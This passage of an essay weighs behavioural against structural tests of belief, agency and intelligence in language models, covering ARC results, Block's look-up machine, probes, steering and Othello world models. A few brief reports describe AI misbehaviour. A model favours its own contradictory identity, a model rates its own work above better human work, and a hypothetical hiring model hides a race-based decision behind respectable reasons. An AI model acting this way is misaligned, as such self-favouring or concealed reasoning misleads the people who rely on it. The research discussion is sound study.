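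Llama's score rules out simple copying, but a predictor could also get that score by learning that assistants obey their users. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when the required sentence was true or expressed a liking for being helpful, and 6% of the time when the sentence said the opposite. The pattern was equally long in both cases, so something about the content affected whether the model complied. Post-training may have given the model a preference, or it may have made "I hate being helpful" a very improbable thing for this assistant to say, and the outputs fit both explanations.

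### Strengthening one of two answers inside a model

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for competition between two answers inside a model. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B prompts such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, Infiniti QX was manufactured by Fiat. Who manufactured Infiniti QX?" The models had already learned the right answer, Nissan. Each wrote out its reasoning before giving a final answer.

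To see which answer was stronger at each point, the researchers copied an internal state into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Nissan, they counted the state as representing Nissan. They averaged these results over many states and subtracted the score for the false answer from the score for the true one. A positive number means the true answer was stronger.

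For Gemma, the median score was 0.45 when the prompt contained no false claim and −0.35 when it asserted one. When the prompt mentioned the false answer in a neutral sentence, the median was 0.34, so asserting the answer had an effect beyond that of the word appearing. A claim credited to an encyclopedia lowered the score more than one credited to an anonymous Reddit post (−0.40 against −0.22). Llama's scores moved in the same directions but stayed positive throughout.

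The researchers then strengthened the answer that the model had not chosen by adding a state that represented it to later steps of the reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success if the gap between the scores for the two answers moved in the intended direction, whether or not the model changed its answer. For example, if the true answer led by 3 points before the intervention and by 2.5 afterwards, the attempt was a success, even though the model would still give the true answer. They report success rates of 66.7% to 85.4%, depending on the model, the task and the answer, where chance would give 50%.

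In another test, the models saw 30 labelled examples and then had to classify the strength of their own internal answers as low, medium or high. On factual questions they were right 42–54% of the time, against 33% by chance. When the researchers inserted a state representing the false answer, Gemma's "high" ratings for that answer rose from 17% to 47%, although the prompt had not changed. This suggests that the ratings depend partly on the model's internal state.

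Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call the representations beliefs, because they guide what the model does, and the final answer an action. On those definitions, the results support belief-guided agency. But a pure predictor also has to represent "Fiat" before writing it, and strengthening that representation should make "Fiat" more likely. A pure predictor would also learn that people trust encyclopedias more than Reddit. The experiment shows that these representations help cause the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model has a goal in giving it.

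### Ability and willingness

A model can fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these by testing each part of a task on its own. Their main measure is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R-R_0}{R^*-R_0},$$

where $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R^*$ is the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it does its best.

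In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several simulated blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about 10%. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error. To estimate $R^*$, the researchers first asked the model only to find the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks that look tallest. Suppose random choices give an average tower of 15 cm and the simulated builder reaches 17 cm. A model that reaches 16 cm then scores 0.5.

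The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1, even with at most five blocks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it measured each block only once and built a poor pair of towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests the score reflects a fairly general feature of each model.

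The method assumes that the model understands how the parts fit together, and the researchers' inspection of the logs mostly supports this. The score also reflects only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a model trained to finish quickly might score badly because it was pursuing speed instead. A predictor might take only one measurement because people in its training text rarely describe taking ten. A high score wouldn't establish agency on a richer definition, since a short program that measured every block 100 times and stacked the two tallest would score close to 1.

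*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) examines models' own preferences. According to Imran and colleagues, larger models had fewer circular preferences and were more decisive. Random answers are circular for a quarter of all sets of three options on average, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The trend therefore shows that larger models' choices are less random. It also counts against the idea that next-token prediction keeps preferences equally circular however capable a model becomes.

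There are good reasons to doubt that such preferences amount to goals. A program that always picks the alphabetically first option never gives circular answers, and a predictor that always wrote as the same person would rarely do so. The circular choices Goldstein describes and the exploitable ones *Revealed Rationality* reports also count against stable goals. The betting experiment shows that a model's choices can be consistent with one another without matching its statements elsewhere. To count as a goal, a stated preference should also affect what the model does when nobody is asking about preferences.

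### Contradictions in a model's description of itself

A model with a general drive to remove contradictions should reject a contradictory account of what it is. *The Artificial Self* tested this by giving each model a description of its identity and asking how much it would like to switch to various others. One description identified the model with its weights but also included statements contradicting this, and models rated it clearly the worst. The researchers suggest that prediction explains the result, because a coherent character is easier to model than an incoherent one.

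A follow-up experiment in 2026 used more contradictory descriptions and five models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Grok 4.3. It collected 29,400 ratings. Every coherent description again had a higher average rating than its contradictory version, even though the models never saw the two together. But when the model had started with a contradictory description, that description received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups and the second highest in the other 12.

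Most of this loyalty came from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which preferred their starting description in every set-up. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the contradictions. Grok often pointed them out in other descriptions while calling its own consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed them in its own description too, but sometimes argued that they reflected real uncertainty, or that someone had planted them and it could ignore them.

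A predictor playing the character in its prompt would also tend to endorse that character and criticise contradictions elsewhere, because people do. So the follow-up shows only that a prompt can easily outweigh a preference for coherence, not that models lack one.

The table compares the main experiments.

| Study | What it measured | Main result | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
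|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | Whether evidence shifts probabilities as Bayes' rule requires | Correlation of 0.48–0.74, higher in larger models | That evidence affects the models' probabilities at random | Pure prediction, since the models had no other training |
| Pal and colleagues | Updating, betting and defending answers | Large errors in updating; bets often against stated beliefs | That answers to one kind of question reliably predict the others | Beliefs that the questions measured badly |
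| Kim and colleagues | Drift over repeated answers | Drift over about five answers, then stability | That the models' probabilities are stable from the start | Copying of earlier answers |
| Tsujimura and colleagues | Consistency as a conversation grows | No gain from size alone; a gain from code and mathematics | That larger size is enough for consistency | Pure prediction, since further pre-training produced the gain |
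| Yang and Yeung | Response to pressure and to evidence | 77–91% gave in to pressure; a witness's reliability made little difference | That these models change their answers only for good reasons | Imitation of people who give in; a trained wish to agree |
| Camassa and Shiller | Instructions against patterns | Models followed 1–99% of instructions to give a fixed answer | That every model simply copies its past replies | A predictor that has learned how assistants behave |
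| Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | Whether internal representations affect answers | Scores moved as intended in 66.7–85.4% of cases | That the representations have no effect on the answer | A predictor with no aims |
| Everitt and colleagues | Use of available abilities for a given goal | Most models fell short of full use | That lack of ability explains every failure | Competing aims; imitation of half-hearted work |
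| *Utility Engineering* | Consistency of preferences | Fewer circular choices in larger models | That larger models choose at random | A fixed rule or a consistently imitated character |
| Identity experiments | Ratings of contradictory self-descriptions | Low ratings in general, high ratings from models that start with them | That models always reject contradictory identities | Role-play that follows the prompt |

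## Behaviour-based tests and the case for them

Most of these results fit both a system with beliefs or aims and a predictor that writes as if it had them. People who favour behaviour-based tests can accept this and question how much the difference matters. If both systems would find the same errors in a proof, someone who needs the proof checked has no reason to prefer one to the other.

Behaviour-based tests are also easier to agree on. An examiner can mark a translation without any theory of what a mind is, and can give the same passage to a person, a language model or a dictionary program. The tests of goal-directedness compared models from three companies without looking inside any of them.

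### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now called the Turing test, a judge has to tell a machine from a person.

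Typed messages hide differences that have nothing to do with thinking, and the questions can cover almost any subject. Turing's examples include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Turing saw that the imitation game might be unfair to machines, since a machine could think very differently from a person and lose because of it. He replied that this needn't trouble us if a machine does well. Passing is therefore supposed to be good evidence of thinking, even though a machine might fail only because it is unlike us.

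The game also rewards human weaknesses. In Turing's sample answers, the player takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets 105,621, which is 100 too low. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Legg and Hutter mention a human player whom a judge took for a machine because the judge thought nobody could know that much about Shakespeare. Judges can also be too generous. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. Joseph Weizenbaum invented the program, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

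### One score for all environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that needed no judges and did not treat people as the standard. They started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, anything that chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. Each environment $\mu$ responds to those actions with observations and rewards. The rewards set the goal, so the tester doesn't have to explain it in words, just as a trainer can teach a dog with food. $E$ is the set of all environments with computable rules and rewards that never total more than 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit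 halves the environment's weight.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter think that an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Agents that guess like people score better on average under these weights. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that every possible rule has the same weight.

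Suppose there were only two environments. In the first, adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's, an agent presses one of two buttons each round and earns a reward whenever it switches buttons. The rewards on offer are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so an agent that always switches earns a total of 1. The second environment is a game of chess with a reward of 1 for winning. If the shortest descriptions of the two environments are 10 and 20 bits long, their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576.

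| Agent | Reward for switching | Reward for chess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion that otherwise repeats one action | 0 | 1 | 0.00000095 |
| Agent that always switches | 1 | 0 | 0.00098 |
| Agent that acts at random | 0.5 | About 0 | 0.00049 |

The chess program scores about 500 times lower than an agent that acts at random. Legg and Hutter would accept a low score for such a specialist. They point out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be a strong player if the rules changed, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until someone reprogrammed it.

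But *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that the preference for simplicity makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with descriptions of 100 bits or less, although nearly all environments are more complex. Running a laboratory would add almost nothing to the score. An agent could therefore score highly without being able to do most of the work that people want from AI.

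### Why nobody can calculate the score

No program can calculate $K$ for every environment. Showing that a 20-bit description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs keep running, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually stop and produce the same output. There are also infinitely many environments to try.

Legg and Hutter therefore call their formula a definition of intelligence rather than a test. They suggest approximating it by testing agents in a large sample of randomly generated environments, using a complexity measure that also accounts for running time. The C-Test, an existing test of letter sequences, already did something similar for pattern-finding. It assigns a complexity of 9 to the sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) and 14 to the harder sequence c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (next letter d).

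A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula requires a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that fixes this language. Suppose we choose one with the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 3 bits to describe and the button game takes 15. The chess program now scores 0.125 and the agent that always switches scores 0.00003, which reverses their ranking.

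Changing the reference machine can lengthen descriptions by only a limited number of bits, because a program of fixed length lets one machine imitate another. But a difference of 17 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 131,072. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the measure is entirely subjective. It still depends on someone's decision about which environments count as simple, and counting tasks requires a similar decision about what a task is.

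### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to inferring intelligence from skill at all. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, which is evidence of a general ability to learn. A program's skill may instead come from its developers, who can build in knowledge of the game or supply huge amounts of training data. With enough of either, Chollet argues, developers can give a system any level of skill without improving its ability to cope with something new.

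This objection applies especially to language models, because developers seldom know everything in the training text. A high score on a law exam may show that a model can reason about law, or that it has seen thousands of similar questions.

Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two systems reach 80% accuracy at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10 million. A test of skill would rank them equally, but Chollet would consider the first far more intelligent if both had started with the same knowledge and experience. If the first had already practised many similar games, the comparison would be unfair. The tester therefore needs to know about a system's past as well as its answers, but doesn't need to look inside it.

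### The ARC tests in late 2026

Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to reduce the advantage of past training. It is a set of visual puzzles that require no language and very little knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second, such as removing everything except the largest shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

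People find these puzzles fairly easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on private tasks from the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and at least two members of the public solved each task in its successor, ARC-AGI-2. AI systems now do well on both. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

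Not all of these gains show general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-weight network that the company designed for coloured grids and trained entirely on ARC data in about four hours. The network solved 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only 17% of ARC-AGI-2. This is roughly what Chollet's objection predicts for skill that comes from design and practice.

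ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, consists of games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the aim is and how to achieve it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a system's score for each level is

$$\min\left(1,\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right).$$

If a person needs 10 actions, an AI system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A system that tries everything until something works therefore scores very low.

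People could solve every game, while the best leading model tested at the launch scored 0.37%. By July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software designed for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI-specific software, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation that runs the tests had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. In December Faisal reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, also with special software.

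The two scores for GPT-6 Astra show how much a behavioural result can depend on the set-up. The standard software let the model keep only the notes it chose to write, while the other version also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Someone who saw only the lower score would have concluded that the model couldn't solve many games it could solve with a better memory.

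Counting actions also measures only what a system needs to learn during a game, not what it learned in training. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. As The Decoder notes, this pattern is consistent with targeted training but doesn't prove it.

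Outside help can have a similar effect. Using software that people had written for one familiar game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. GPT-6 Astra's results are harder to explain this way, since it did well across many games, often using fewer actions than people did. They are good evidence that a language model can work out new rules quickly, at least in games of this kind. ARC Prize does not claim that the model has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

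### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to the real world. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

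The research group Epoch AI reported a less favourable result the same month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had difficulty identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

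GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against Epoch's standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models are roughly tied on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. So even a broad collection of tests can miss differences that matter to an employer. The two studies are consistent, since a freelance project with a clear brief may be easier than research that includes deciding what is worth reporting.

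An agent that delivers both an acceptable animation and an acceptable financial model has met two standards of success, so by that criterion it does two tasks. But the overall percentage doesn't show how broad an agent's abilities are, because it could reach 41.3% by completing nearly every project of a few kinds or some projects of every kind.

Even success at every kind of project wouldn't show how many mechanisms the agent uses, and it wouldn't change how many tasks the agent has if tasks are counted by training objective. Someone who calls a model a one-task system because it has one training objective can accept every result on the index, but can't predict from that label that the model will be useful for only one thing.

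### A machine that looks up every reply

Block argued that no amount of sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence. In his thought experiment, a large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. They might base the replies on what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. After each further sentence from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

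This machine would give sensible replies for an hour, whatever the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

He makes the same point with a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once. The player copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. The moves are brilliant but aren't evidence of the player's ability. A better behavioural test, such as a game against a single opponent, would reveal this trick, whereas no conversation within the time limit would reveal the look-up machine.

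Nobody could build the machine, as a rough count shows. Block starts from an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

$$(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}.$$

The observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ particles. Even if the programmers saved space by storing just one reply to each thing the judge might say, the judge's 50 sentences would produce $10^{750}$ possibilities. A machine that stored one reply on each particle would run out of space at the judge's sixth sentence.

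Block replies that this doesn't matter, because if intelligence *is* the capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity must be impossible in principle, not just too big to build. Limiting the length of the test is also fair, because human lives are finite. Someone could amend the definition to exclude systems that rely on such an enormous search, but that would be a condition on what happens inside the system, and Block's conclusion is that intelligence depends on what happens inside.

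Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether a system uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it does well in a wide range of environments. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends a behavioural view differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, reveals its lack of intelligence.

Block's argument seems to succeed against the definition, since a claim about what intelligence is has to cover imaginary machines too. It is a much weaker objection to using behaviour as evidence, because we can be sure that a real system handling a long and varied conversation isn't using a complete table. If a judge chooses each remark from only 1,000 possibilities, there are $10^{12}$ possible conversations after four remarks, more than twice the number of weights in Llama 3.1 405B. A network that replies sensibly to nearly all of them has to calculate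 its replies from something more compact than a list.

The size of the test therefore matters, since a table can easily hold every answer to a small one, such as the sums modulo 113. Ruling out a complete table still leaves many other possible methods. Block suggests combining a modest collection of stored conversations with tricks like those of Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program. Such a machine might do as well as most people in a test, since people get bored, misread questions and ramble. Longer tests and newly invented problems make such success less likely, but they can't show which method a system used.

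### Whether a definition should mention the process

In his work distinguishing task-based from generalisation-based AI, Ngo used a simplified form of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. He later said in an online exchange that he would prefer a definition based on cognitive processes such as planning and abstraction. He thought a behavioural definition had been a good place to start when people were more reluctant to discuss highly general AI.

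His correspondent worried that Legg and Hutter's definition makes greater intelligence beneficial by definition. The definition does allow an intelligent agent to do badly in a particular environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner gives a player $10 for each "yes", but will shoot the player for saying "yes" in the thirteenth round. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by luck. But an agent with a lower weighted score across all environments is less intelligent by definition, however sophisticated its thinking.

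The correspondent's more realistic example was a negotiation in which people trust someone who can prove that they aren't very clever. If situations like this were common enough, the behavioural definition would rank the less clever negotiator higher, and a cognitive definition would not. Ngo agreed that the two definitions could rank agents differently, but didn't think that was the main reason to prefer a cognitive one. Even if both ranked every possible agent in the same order, he expected the cognitive definition to be more useful for understanding advanced AI. The correspondent cared mainly about cases where the rankings differ, and was unsure whether the cognitive definition would still be better if no important cases existed.

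Block's machine is such a case in principle, because it would get the same behavioural score as the person it imitates. It is less clear how often the rankings differ among systems that people can build. But the cognitive account is useful even where the rankings agree. Suppose two programs correctly add every pair of numbers up to 100. If we know that one looks up its answers and the other adds digit by digit, we can predict which will fail at 101 without testing either.

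## Structure-based tests and the case for them

People who favour structure-based tests think many important questions about AI systems are like the one about the two adding programs, because people will use the systems in situations nobody has tested.

On AXRP, Hase said the best argument for looking inside models is that tests can't catch everything. An exam may show that a model knows some biology, but testers can't try every situation in which it might use that knowledge. If they could see that a sound method had produced the answers, they would have reason to expect good answers to new questions too.

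Some claims are also directly about the mechanism. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of honesty. People are honest in a behavioural sense if they tend to tell the truth, and in a mechanistic sense if they value telling it. A con artist who tells the truth for years to win someone's trust is honest only in the behavioural sense. If intelligence and agency are like honesty in this respect, good behaviour is evidence for them but is not the same thing. Block reached the same conclusion from his look-up machine.

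Language models are unusually easy to examine in this way because researchers can read every number inside a model, change any of them, and restart the model from exactly the same state, none of which is possible with a person. On the other hand, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that economists can learn what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it.

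Herrmann and Levinstein also imagine a model that interviews job applicants and explains its recommendations. The model could base a recommendation on an applicant's race and still give respectable reasons for it. An employer could check for this without looking inside the model, by changing only the applicant's race, but would have to think of every such factor in advance.

### How probes, ablation and steering work

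A transformer processes text in a series of layers. For each token, it holds a list of numbers, often thousands long, which every layer modifies. This list is the network's internal state at that token. The numbers have no obvious meaning, so researchers need ways to find out what information they carry and how the network uses it.

A *probe* is a small model that learns to read one piece of information from internal states. To build one for singular and plural nouns, researchers run a language model on many sentences, record its state at each noun, and label the noun. They train the probe on most of these examples and test it on the rest. The probe receives only the internal state, never the words. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, multiplies each number in the state $x$ by a weight and adds up the results. It can then turn the total into a probability:

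$$p(\text{plural})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}.$$

Suppose a state consists of two numbers, (3, 1) for plural nouns and (1, 3) for singular ones. A probe with the weights $w=(1,-1)$ gets totals of 2 and −2, so it gives "plural" a probability of 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. The weights define a direction, and moving a state in that direction raises the probability that the probe gives to "plural".

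*Ablation* removes something from the network to see what changes. Researchers can switch off a whole component, such as an attention head, or remove only the part of the state that lies along one direction:

$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

This turns (3, 1) into (2, 2), from which the probe can't tell whether the noun is singular or plural. *Steering* adds to the state instead:

$$x'=x+\alpha w.$$

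Setting $\alpha=-2$ changes (3, 1) to (1, 3), the state for a singular noun. If the model's verb prediction after "People" depends on this direction, the change should make "is" more likely than "are".

The probe alone could not have shown that the model uses the direction. Similarly, the temperature of a car's oil indicates roughly how long the engine has been running, although no part of the engine uses that temperature to keep time. A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself from traces of the input, in which case its success reflects the probe's abilities more than the network's.

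Experiments that change a model's internal states, known as *interventions*, address this problem. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In 2025, researchers at Anthropic identified *features*, patterns of internal activity that they could associate with concepts, including some for Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore been using an intermediate step that did not appear in its output, although the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

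Interventions can mislead too. Removing a component may do general damage, as Li and Subramani found with whole blocks of neurons. If removing it changes nothing, another part of the network may have taken over its role. A strong intervention can also force an output that the model's normal computation would not produce. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers had to add features at several times their usual strength to get the expected answer.

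### A board the network never saw

The best-known demonstration that training on prediction can produce a world model uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token stood for a square where a player can place a disc, so the network received each game as a string of up to 60 arbitrary symbols. The input included no statement of the rules and no description of the board.

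On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games couldn't explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table shows the lowest error rate in any layer.

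| Type of probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe was itself a small neural network. If it had been computing the board from traces of the moves in the network's activations, it should have done well on the untrained network too. It succeeded only on the trained network, which suggests that training had made the board readable from the activations.

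To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues kept the probe fixed and adjusted the internal state until the probe read one chosen square differently, for instance as black instead of white. If $B'$ is the desired board and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading is from it, each small adjustment is

$$x'\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x),B')}{\partial x}.$$

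When they changed only one layer, the next layer could restore the original disc, so they repeated the change in each of the last five layers. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If four moves were legal and the network's top four included only three of them, that counted as two errors, one for the missing legal move and one for the illegal move in its place.

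In 1,000 test cases, the network's predictions after the change averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These positions couldn't have appeared in training, so the network must have been calculating legal moves from its representation of the board.

The Othello result is strong evidence that a system trained only on next-token prediction can model the situation its tokens come from, in this case the state of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports similar board representations in seven other language models trained on the game, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2. The result isn't evidence of agency, because the original network was trained on random games and its training did not favour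 winning moves.

Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games between people, mostly from championships. They changed the represented colour of each disc in turn and measured the effect on the top prediction. In the network trained on random games, almost the only discs that affected the prediction were those that made the predicted move legal. Many more discs mattered in the network trained on human games, as one would expect if strong players' moves depend on the whole board. Both networks had the same training objective and format, so neither criterion would have distinguished what they had learned.

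### Planning in chess and in verse

Planning involves representing both the present position and what might come next. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network in Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself. The full program searches through possible continuations, but the paper examines the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass.

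"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used difficult puzzles with one best line of play. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time. Disturbing the network's information about the square where a later move would land had an unusually large effect on its immediate choice of move. The paper also identified attention heads that carry information between the squares of earlier and later moves, and tested them by ablation.

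Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers more than one line and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

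A network that looks ahead doesn't always play the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which the network found the solution partway through its computation and then played something else. According to the paper, the look-ahead still operated, but learned preferences for certain moves overrode it. Someone who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed that it always decided the move would mispredict these moves.

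Chess may reward looking ahead more than most tasks do, and Jenner and colleagues warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models. In a more direct test from 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose each word only when it got there and look for a suitable rhyme at the end, which could have produced the same text.

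They then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In a poem about moonlight, inserting "green" changed the line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green." They also tried this kind of change at other points in one couplet and it had no effect, so the planning happened at the line break.

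This result shows that a next-token predictor can take account of words it has yet to write. It doesn't show that Claude always plans. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some. The experiment also doesn't distinguish composing a poem from predicting one, because knowing the rhyme in advance helps to predict the words that lead up to it.

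### Information that the next token does not need

It may seem odd that training on the next token would produce a rhyme that the model needs only seven words later. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how this can happen. They identify three ways in which the loss can lead a network to store information at a given token:

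- In *direct learning*, the information improves the prediction of the very next token.
- In *pre-caching*, it improves later predictions. Attention heads at later tokens read the states of earlier ones, so an error at a later token also changes what the network learns to store earlier.
- In *circuit sharing*, the information is useful at some other point in the text. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so it may carry out a computation everywhere because it helps somewhere.

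Pre-caching would explain the rhyme. If the loss on "rabbit" depends on what the model stored at the line break, training can improve what it stores there.

Rofin and colleagues tested their account on a network trained on Othello. At any point in a game, some squares make no difference to which moves are legal next. Linear probes decode these squares less accurately than the others, though still better than chance. The researchers retrained the network, tracked each adjustment, and found that direct learning had contributed nothing measurable to the representation of these squares, while pre-caching and circuit sharing had both helped.

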